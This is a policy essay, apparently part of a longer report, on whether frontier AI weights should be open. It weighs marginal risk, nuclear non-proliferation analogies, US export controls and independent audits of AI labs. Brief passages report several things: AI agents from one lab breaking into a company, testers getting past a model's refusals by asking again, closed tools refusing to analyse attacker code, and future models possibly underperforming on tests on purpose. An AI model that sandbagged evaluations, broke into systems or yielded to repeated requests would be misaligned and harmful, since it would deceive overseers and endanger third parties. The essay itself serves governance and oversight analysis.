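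The second judgement dates from February 2024, long before Mythos. It also assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, and Project Glasswing was an attempt to preserve that advantage. So a low marginal risk from open models may depend partly on someone keeping a stronger model closed and giving it to defenders first.

An illustrative calculation shows how much the alternative matters. Suppose that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a serious attack from 2% to 3%. If another developer will publish an equivalent model in six months anyway, withholding this one prevents the increase for only half a year. For small probabilities, the risk averted is approximately

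$$\Delta = (r_{\text{release}} - r_{\text{withhold}}) \times T = (3\% - 2\%) \times 0.5 = 0.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

where the two r's are yearly risks and T is the number of years before an equivalent open model appears. If one would appear in a month, withholding averts less than 0.1 points. If none would appear for three years, it averts about 3 points.

Reducing the probability of the attack by half a percentage point may still matter a lot. If the attack would cause $200 billion of damage, withholding the model for six months prevents an expected $1 billion of damage. That benefit has to be weighed against what researchers, businesses and defenders lose by not having the model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't make this comparison and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

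Marginal reasoning can also mislead when several labs use it at once. If three labs have equivalent models and each expects the others to publish within a month, each will conclude that holding back would achieve almost nothing, and all three will publish. Had they all held back, they would have averted a percentage point of risk for every year they kept it up. A calculation that is correct for one lab may therefore be a poor guide for a government, which can set a rule for all of them.

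### What a delay of four to seven months is worth

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI compared models on 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill, and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

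The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't guarantee success against a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. AISI also warned that the results don't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Developers have since released newer open models. For AI capabilities overall, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar gap of four to eight months, based on external data.

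In the earlier calculation, a four-month delay averts about 0.33 percentage points of risk and a seven-month delay about 0.58. The calculation gives every month the same risk, but the first months after a new hacking tool appears may be by far the most dangerous, because nobody has yet fixed the flaws it can find.

Suppose instead that an immediate release would raise the yearly chance of a serious attack from 2% to 6% for six months, until defenders had patched their systems, and leave it at 3% afterwards. If defenders get a closed version six months before an equivalent open one appears, they can patch their systems while the yearly chance is still 2%. The delay then avoids half a year of a four-point increase in the yearly chance, which reduces the risk by 2 percentage points. It helps much less if defenders don't have the closed model or don't install the patches.

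AISI likewise described the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare, but many defenders lack that access. Hugging Face used open models to defend itself in July, and a longer gap would have left it with weaker tools. The open models were also cheap for attackers. At advertised prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open Chinese model. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the same money.

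Withholding a model's weights doesn't determine how long open models will lag behind it, because customers can train a new open model on its outputs. A restricted release, like that of Mythos Preview, should slow this down because fewer people can collect outputs. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within six to twelve months.

One proposal would make release depend on society's preparation rather than on a fixed delay. The essay *Thoughts on open source AI* compares releasing a model to publishing a flaw in widely used cryptography. Researchers who find such a flaw usually tell the affected organisations first, give them time to fix it, and then publish. A developer of an open model would similarly disclose what harm the model could do, then publish the weights once society had protected itself, for example by getting every DNA-synthesis company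 to screen its orders. The developer could release a model immediately if it added no significant danger.

Cryptographers set a deadline, which gives companies a reason to hurry. The AI proposal has no deadline, so the organisations that need to improve their defences could block a release by doing nothing. The essay suggests fining those that delay. It also concedes that if defences take too long to build, the plan becomes a ban on open models "with extra steps", and it expresses only about 50% confidence in its argument. Even so, the proposal improves on the usual positions by not assuming that a danger is permanent or that defenders will be ready on release day.

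### Open models that resist misuse

Developers could publish more capable models with less risk if they could build safeguards that kept working after the weights were released, but most current safeguards don't. Refusal training is easy to reverse, and sometimes an attacker doesn't need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

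Making a model forget dangerous knowledge is a deeper intervention, but Che and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can quickly bring the knowledge back. Petropoulos and colleagues report that critics of the field say its protections either weaken useful abilities or don't hold, but think it is too early to give up on them and want more investment.

Amodei described research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as promising, but gave no results. If a developer could confine a dangerous ability to one part of a model, it could delete that part before publishing the rest. The developer would then need to test how much an attacker would have to spend to train the ability back in. Ideally, this would cost nearly as much as training a new model from scratch. If it were much cheaper, a single attacker could restore the ability and share the altered copy.

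These methods look more promising for biology than for hacking. Knowledge of how to modify a virus is fairly specialised, and most users would never need it. But Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which is much of what customers pay for. A model that couldn't find security flaws would also be worse at fixing them.

Because no safeguard is reliable, Petropoulos and colleagues also want protection outside the model, such as stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and better security at power grids and nuclear plants. These measures also protect against attacks by human experts or with the help of closed models. But they take time to put in place, so there is still a case for delaying release until then.

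### Publishing research without publishing the model

A lab that withholds its weights can still publish much of its research. Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it didn't reveal too much about other things. Rivals can adopt a published safety method. Outsiders can also find mistakes in it, which matters because a lab gets less feedback about safety than about performance. Developers soon notice if a new training method makes a model worse at coding, but a faulty safety method may appear to work for years.

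The proviso matters because safety methods often improve the product. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers is a standard way to make it less harmful, and also a large part of what turned text predictors into useful assistants. Better monitoring of AI agents reduces the risk of accidents and lets companies give the agents more work. Publishing such methods makes careful rivals safer, but it may also help all rivals develop AI faster. On Bostrom's account of the race, that could leave everyone less time to work on safety.

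The reasons for withholding powerful models don't justify keeping all safety research secret. A method for detecting when a model is sabotaging its work gives a competitor little commercial advantage, and a rival that doesn't use it could endanger everyone. A method that makes training cheaper and slightly safer is more likely to speed up the race between labs. Some results could help people cause harm, such as the details of an unpatched software flaw or a working way to bypass a biological-weapons filter. A lab can report these privately to the people who need to fix them. For many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, Anthropic published only a cryptographic fingerprint and promised to reveal the details after a fix was in place.

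Bostrom also distinguished technical details from information about what a lab's systems can do, what it expects to build next, and how it makes decisions. Openness about capabilities could intensify the race, but it gives governments and the public time to prepare. He generally welcomed openness about a lab's goals and governance, because rivals who expect to benefit from its success have less reason to cut corners to beat it. A lab can disclose all of that without giving anyone its weights or training methods, so the risk of misuse doesn't justify secrecy about how it is run.

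## The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation

People who want only a few groups to have powerful AI often compare it with nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have. The comparison suits labs that keep their models private, but the nuclear system depends on inspectors as well as secrecy. Anyone who uses the comparison to defend closed AI should therefore also say who will inspect the companies.

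### How the nuclear system works

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and a typical uranium weapon needs about 90%. Raising that share, called enrichment, takes large plants full of centrifuges. Plutonium is extracted from used reactor fuel, which also takes a special plant. A country that knows how to design a bomb still can't build one without these materials, so governments try to control the materials and the few kinds of plant that make them.

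The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promised not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, with no deadline. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology, on equal terms according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

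The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't making any. The IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* explains that the agency has the right and the duty to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in a country with a comprehensive agreement. The country declares its material, and inspectors measure it, put seals and cameras on stores, and return to see whether anything is missing. The IAEA reported that inspectors made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024.

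The five nuclear-weapon states face much lighter inspection. They decide which facilities to offer, and the IAEA chooses among those. The offers cover civilian sites, according to the Arms Control Association. The IAEA's findings for 2024 covered ten selected facilities in the five countries combined, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency reports.

Inspectors find it easier to confirm that declared material is still there than to rule out a secret stock. Iraq's covert weapons programme was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, but countries can decline to sign it. In 2024 the agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 182 countries with comprehensive agreements. For another 92 it could conclude this only about the declared material, and for the remaining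 15 it drew no conclusion.

Inspections can also stop. The IAEA lost access to some key Iranian sites in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed them. A year later, the agency still didn't know what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, Space War reported in *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*.

### Why most countries never built a bomb

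Carl Robichaud, who helps run the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, argues in the magazine Asterisk that most countries able to build a nuclear bomb weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, a forecast based on the assumption that countries able to build a bomb would do so.

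He credits several pressures that reinforced one another. The superpowers promised to defend allies that gave up on building a bomb. Exporting countries agreed on lists of equipment that they would sell only under safeguards. Countries that cheated faced the threat of sanctions and military force. Perhaps most important, a norm developed that respectable countries don't acquire nuclear weapons.

Much of this came late. Robichaud describes the treaty in its early years as "akin to a white picket fence". Stronger controls came only in response to India's nuclear test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's programme. He concludes that people shouldn't despair if the first rules for AI look weak.

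The history of nuclear weapons is good evidence that a powerful technology does not have to spread just because it can. But non-proliferation required persuading fewer than 200 governments, many of which risked losing a superpower's protection. Persuasion might also work on the few companies that can train a frontier model. It would work much less well on the millions of people who could download one, including criminal gangs, which cannot be offered security guarantees.

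### Three controls borrowed from weapons policy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws the most detailed parallel with nuclear non-proliferation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They propose three controls to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states.

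| Control | What it protects | Counterpart in weapons policy |
|---|---|---|
| Compute security | Advanced AI chips | Tracking enriched uranium and chemical ingredients |
| Information security | Model weights and sensitive research | Guarding weapons secrets |
| AI security | Models in use, against misuse and loss of control | Screening DNA orders; safeguards against accidents and unauthorised use |

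Compute security would work much like the accounting for uranium. A company selling advanced chips would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officials would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to check whether the chips were still there. Owners would have to prove they had disposed of worn-out chips, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

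Chips could also report their own location, which uranium can't. A landmark computer sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance d from the landmark satisfies

$$d \le \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

where c is the speed of light and Δt is the time for the round trip. A reply within two milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so a chip in the wrong country would fail to prove that it was in the right one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such a chip could then disable itself.

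The other two controls depend heavily on the labs, which have to guard their models' weights against theft and run filters that stop customers from misusing the models. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, for example, were missing from part of its operations for eleven months. If governments rely on labs to stop proliferation, somebody needs to check the labs' work.

### Testing the comparison

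Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train models and their scores on standard tests. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, call the need for a scarce physical input a "fortunate similarity", but they think there are no other important similarities.

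Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, don't think chips are scarce enough for the comparison to hold. They point to reports of large-scale smuggling to China and expect Chinese companies to eventually reproduce much of the supply chain. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same chips. The high correlation between computing power and model capability doesn't show otherwise, because newer models tend to have both more computing power and better algorithms.

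Bomb-grade uranium has few ordinary users, so an unexplained stock of it is alarming in itself, but businesses buy AI chips in huge numbers for harmless work. An inspector with a complete register of chips would know where a developer could train a dangerous model but not whether it was doing so.

The comparison fails badly because model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied. At one byte each, the 816 billion weights of Meta's Muse Spark Open would fit on a single large hard drive. A country that gives away uranium has less of it afterwards, while a developer that shares its weights still has them all, and each recipient has a full copy. Nuclear inspectors can also detect missing material by comparing how much went in with how much came out, but this method would not reveal the theft of a model, because the original weights stay where they were.

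Klyman and Piliero also argue that peaceful and military uses are easier to separate for nuclear technology than for AI. A power station can run without bomb-grade fuel, but a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent. The nuclear distinction is less sharp than they suggest, since the treaty lets countries enrich uranium for power stations, and Robichaud notes that a country can get very close to a bomb without breaking its obligations. But inspectors can at least measure enrichment. A 2015 agreement limited Iran to 3.67%, and anyone with the right instrument can tell that from 60%. AI has no such scale, so its thresholds are defined with words like "significantly help".

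Nuclear violations also leave physical evidence. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), published by the think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis explain that inspectors can detect even tiny traces of weapons materials. They consider software too intangible for similar methods. That is true of a stolen model on a private computer, but less true of training a new frontier model, which takes an enormous data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily. Satellite images can't show what the chips inside are computing, though, so inspectors would still need access to the building or the hardware.

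Falling costs put any AI control under a time limit. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs C₀ today, that the cost falls by a factor of f every year, and that an attacker has a budget of B. The ability comes within the attacker's reach after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/B)}{\ln f}$$

years. If the cost starts at $1 billion, the attacker has $10 million and the cost falls threefold each year, this takes about 4.2 years. If it falls tenfold, it takes two. These figures are invented, but they show that a control on training may need replacing within a few years.

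Nuclear bombs were also expected to get cheaper. A secret American study in 1963 suggested that their cost might fall by a factor of two to five, but most countries still went without them. A lower price matters much more when the possible buyers include thousands of private groups than when they are governments that have decided against buying.

Most of the organisations that build AI are private. Companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero. Private ownership makes control harder but doesn't rule it out. In several countries, private companies run nuclear power stations that the government licenses and inspects. The Outer Space Treaty makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space, and Klyman and Piliero suggest this rule as a model for AI.

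Horowitz and Kahn add that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old bomb transforms its global position. AI's value, by contrast, rises gradually with performance. There may therefore be no single point at which access to a model should be limited to a few, and a rule would have to specify the dangerous ability it was meant to contain. The comparison works better for a model that can help make a pandemic virus than for "powerful AI" in general.

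### What the critics want instead

Most of these critics still want some oversight of the companies. Afina and Lewis favour something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged launches, "robust auditing requirements" and thorough risk assessments. Klyman and Piliero want developers of advanced commercial systems to carry out risk assessments in secure facilities before release. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to work through existing regulators and standards bodies, including those for medicines and aviation. Rejecting the nuclear comparison is therefore not a reason to take a lab's word about safety.

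Some of the criticism is weaker now than when it was made. Afina and Lewis wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of catastrophic risk from AI, and that fear of it distracted from harms already happening. Since then, AI agents have broken into companies, and Claude Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious software flaws. Neither is comparable to a nuclear war, but both make it harder to call the risk hypothetical. Afina and Lewis also argued that software is difficult to contain, and that argument has held up better.

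*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI, and defends the practice. Hatz accepts that AI and nuclear technology differ, but argues that a precedent doesn't have to be similar to be useful. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for rivalry between powerful states, makes ambitious proposals thinkable, and offers warnings from policies that failed. Learning that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is also useful.

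One of those warnings is that secrecy is hard to maintain. Before the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their work on nuclear fission secret, with limited or ambiguous success. Soviet spies later infiltrated the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, despite its military security. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord took this as a reason against leaving AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because even a lab with security as good as the Manhattan Project's would have rival teams close behind and little time left for the work.

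Nuclear history also offers a reason to share safety technology. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States shared permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, with the Soviet Union. Each side was safer if the other's bombs had locks. But according to Hatz, a study of nuclear cooperation found that helping a rival with complex safety technology takes close technical contact and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing its secrets. An AI lab that wanted to help a competitor monitor its models might face the same difficulty.

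### Who would have to accept inspection

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, argued in June 2026 that inspectors had to return to Iran under its interim peace accord with the United States, although an Iranian minister had said there were no plans to admit them. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) quotes Grossi as saying, "Intentions are not enough." Reactors are inspected because they would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so a country that refuses inspection can't use that danger to claim the benefit of the doubt.

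The same reasoning applies to a lab that calls its models too dangerous to publish. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* (2026) summarised Amodei's position as keeping frontier models with "a small number of accountable labs". If nobody can check the labs, that policy limits their number without making them accountable.

Inspectors can check nuclear plants even though some information about the plants is secret. The IAEA's standard agreement requires the agency to protect commercial secrets that its inspectors learn. AI labs and their inspectors could make the same arrangement.

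Secrecy may also work worst against those with the most resources. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that spying on most AI companies would take only one unknown flaw in Slack, the office messaging program, or in the iPhone. If they are right, a foreign intelligence service might know more about a lab's safety problems than the lab's own government or customers do.

But the nuclear system applies its strict inspections to countries that agreed not to have the bomb, while the countries that have it decide what to show. Frontier labs resemble the countries with the bomb. An AI regime that copied this arrangement would scrutinise start-ups, universities and foreign buyers of chips, but let the companies with the most dangerous models choose which tests outsiders saw.

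The promise to disarm hasn't made up for the unequal treatment. It has no deadline, and a bargain that leaves one side's duties open-ended tends to cause resentment. The United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended. The treaty's members meet every few years to review it, and in 2026 they failed to agree for the third review in a row, this time because of Iran (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Six months later, they were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy (Khotcholava, 2026, *The fault lines that persist six months on*).

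Arms control between the superpowers is a better precedent for inspecting the labs. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. Both countries were powerful and secretive, and each accepted the visits because it got the same access to the other. Rival labs could make a similar trade through a neutral inspector, without seeing each other's models.

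Inspectors would also need an agreed standard. Robichaud points out that the IAEA can do its job because experts know what safe operation of a reactor looks like and which activities could lead to a bomb. In 2023, he saw no such agreement about AI. The labs' safety frameworks don't provide a common standard, because each company sets its own thresholds.

### The danger of concentrated power

Keeping AI in few hands reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but makes misuse by those few much more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a "strategic monopoly", an advantage so large that one country could ignore its rivals' nuclear weapons and do as it liked. They compare that country to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs. They also think that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government impossible to remove. A company that controlled the best models could also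 gain enormous influence over its own government.

Other countries are unlikely to accept a monopoly just because its holder promises to be responsible. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviets did so because they believed the plan would preserve American dominance. The study concludes that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Hatz also notes the criticism that a "club" of advanced countries controlling chips would deepen the division between rich and poor.

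Publishing a model's weights would give everyone the model, but those with more chips would still have more power. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on how many chips it has as well as on how good its models are. A government or company with a million chips can run far more copies of a public model than a university with a hundred. Open weights would still let the university study the model and use it without asking permission, which would protect it from a supplier's arbitrary decisions.

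Hendrycks and colleagues have more confidence in sabotage. They argue that if a country tried to win a monopoly, its rivals would spy on the project, then secretly damage its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres, and bomb them as a last resort. Expecting this, no country would try. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already exists.

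The threat of sabotage could also produce some openness, because a country might accept inspections to show that its data centres were running ordinary services. That is the most useful part of the idea for verification. But the threat is dangerous, because a government would have to judge from incomplete intelligence when a rival was close to a monopoly, and a wrong guess could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the risk of escalation, and want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond. Sabotage by foreign rivals also would not stop a company or government from abusing AI at home.

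Preventing the abuse of a powerful technology at home requires limits on those who hold it. Nuclear forces divide control among several people so that no single officer can launch a weapon. A lab could similarly require several people to approve any use of its strongest models with the safeguards removed. Outside inspectors would have to confirm that the lab followed this rule, and they would need to answer to someone other than the lab for this to work. Courts, legislatures and a free press could then act on what the inspectors found.

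### How Washington switched off two models

The US government showed in June 2026 how much control a government can have over a closed model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including one living in the United States, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The order applied even if the weights stayed in the country, because the government treated use of the online service as an export. Even Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for all customers.

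The Next Web called the order the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than at chips. Anthropic warned that the same standard could "halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Three days after the shutdown, about 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it.

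The order also gave foreign competitors an opening. The Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) launched its open model GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the ban as evidence that customers couldn't rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, after closed American tools had refused to analyse the attacker's code.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day. By then, Anthropic had added a classifier to block attempts to exploit software flaws (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). The order may have led to a better safeguard, but the public can't tell how much better.

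The government's case was as hard to check as any lab's safety claim. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the risk, and the government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders had to decide which of two interested parties to believe. An independent inspector with access to the model and the alleged bypass could have told them whether a shutdown was reasonable.

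### What export controls can do about public weights

Khawam notes that export controls can't recall published weights, so controls on open models have to target something else. Officials could still restrict the chips needed to run a large model or put pressure on companies that host it.

The Biden administration acknowledged this limit in January 2025, when it moved to require licences for exporting the weights of some advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule. The exemption made practical sense, but it would have let a company avoid the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights.

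Licences for open models would require developers to find out who was downloading the weights. An analysis in Just Security argues that this would destroy the open access that makes such models useful, while doing little about misuse inside the United States. Another article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China, and would lead universities, start-ups and foreign governments to build on Chinese models.

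In the summer of 2026 Washington considered acting against Chinese models. The White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Sanctions could punish Moonshot and deter American companies from hosting its models, and they might discourage further distillation, but they wouldn't stop criminals who had already downloaded the weights from using them.

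An article in Tech Policy Press that August called a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argued that they should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk. The developer of an open model would have to meet most of those duties before releasing it.

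## How an outside audit with confidential access works

An AI lab would show private evidence to a few outsiders, who would keep the details secret and publish their conclusions, as nuclear inspectors and company auditors do. The lab could then have its claims checked without giving the evidence to rivals and attackers. Readers would have to trust the auditors instead of taking the lab's word, and whether they should depends on what the auditors saw, how hard they looked and who paid them.

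In 2020, Miles Brundage and his co-authors asked only for a task force to study audits of AI companies. Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and in January 2026 launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that wants frontier models to undergo outside audits (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published at the same time, sets out the full proposal, including what auditors should examine and how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Some contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could expect more work if labs adopted the idea.

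### Why publication falls short

Brundage and colleagues accept that labs should publish more, but argue that publication can't replace an audit. Labs have good reasons to keep many safety details confidential, and interpreting those details takes expertise. Public reports also rarely show exactly how a company ran a test, or whether it softened or left out bad results.

They expect these problems to get worse. Labs may keep their most dangerous models for internal use or for selected customers, and may publish less about their safeguards so that attackers can't learn how to break them. Future models may also deliberately do badly on tests, which would make their answers less informative to anyone who can't examine the models' internals.

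In an audit, as they define it, the auditor verifies the company's claims and also judges its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Without that second task, a company could pass by claiming very little. For example, almost every lab could truthfully say "We thought about safety before deploying this system", so people would learn little from an auditor confirming it.

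### What an audit covers

The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. It leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Brundage and colleagues checked these categories against the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The only incidents that didn't fit involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or didn't cause very serious harm.

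Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate assessment of one model can miss risks elsewhere in the lab. The flagship model may be well controlled while staff use a riskier version internally. The lab may change a filter the week after the test. Several harmless tools may become dangerous when an AI agent combines them. The public service may have excellent security while the model weights are stored on a poorly guarded server. For example, an auditor who tested Claude only as customers used it would have missed the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters.

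An auditor should look at a lab's models and software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The hardware matters because training a large model takes a lot of computing power. If the auditor can account for how the lab used its chips, the lab will find it much harder to hide a model.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much the auditor checked and how much they took on trust.

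| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Most of what the company says is true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions and incidents, staff across the company | Sloppy work, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | The samples are typical and the company isn't deceiving anyone |
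| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and weights, and any process or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

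An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could also report having repeated the company's internal tests and confirmed that managers followed the release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could report that computing records ruled out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant for readers who assume the lab will cheat whenever it can, such as a rival government checking a treaty.

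The assumption that samples are typical matters a lot at AAL-2. Suppose a lab runs its models in N places, k of them lack a safeguard, and the auditor inspects n places at random. The chance of finding at least one fault is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

In an invented example, an auditor inspects five of 20 places at random. If one place has a fault, the auditor has a 25% chance of finding it. If three do, the chance of finding at least one is 60%. If the lab picks the five places and wants to hide the faults, the chance is zero. The example shows why a clean AAL-2 report could miss something like Anthropic's filter gap.

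Brundage and colleagues guess, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. A frontier lab can easily afford these sums, so cost is a weak excuse for refusing an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

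### Access and independence

Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see internal risk assessments, incident reports and records of decisions, interview staff, and test versions of a model that lack its safeguards. To protect the lab's secrets, they borrow methods from other industries. Auditors can work at the lab or on computers it monitors, and the lab can divide sensitive material so that no single auditor sees all of it. Auditors who leak would face legal and professional penalties.

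If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. This would restore some of the suspicion of silent companies that Milgrom's theory of disclosure relies on. The public can't tell a legitimate secret from an embarrassing one, but an auditor who has heard the company's reasons may be able to.

The rules on independence are harder to apply in such a small field. A lead auditor should not directly own shares in the company, but many AI experts own some. Brundage and colleagues would let those experts help with an audit if they disclosed their holdings. They also want waiting periods for people moving between labs and auditors, and a strict separation between auditing and consulting.

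An auditor shouldn't depend too much on one client either. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. An auditor paid equally by every client would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and there aren't many frontier labs. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI might need a higher limit.

Aviation shows what can happen when a company certifies its own work. American regulators had delegated so much authority that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator said they felt "undue pressure" from management.

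Under the proposal, the lab can correct factual errors in a draft report, but the auditor chooses the methods and can widen the inquiry if something looks wrong. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators get the full report. The public gets a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. The lab may write a summary itself, but the auditor has to confirm that it is fair. A conclusion should lapse when the lab makes a change that undermines it, since an audit of one model may provide little information about its replacement a month later.

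### Auditing a claim about stolen weights

Suppose a lab claims that its model weights are protected against theft by criminal groups. An auditor would first have to make the claim precise. It might cover only the flagship model, or also every research version, backup and copy in a customer's data centre. The criminals might be two hackers, or a gang with $10 million and a bribed employee. The public summary would need to include these definitions so that readers could tell which claim the auditor had verified.

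At AAL-1, the auditor would ask for the security policy, an organisation chart, signed statements from managers and an overview of how the lab protects the weights. The auditor would interview a few key staff, look for contradictions in the paperwork, and perhaps read the results of security tests the lab had already commissioned, but would not try to steal anything. The public might read, "We found no serious gap between the lab's policy and the documents it gave us, but we did not test its defences." A lab could therefore pass on excellent paperwork even if it had left a backup unguarded.

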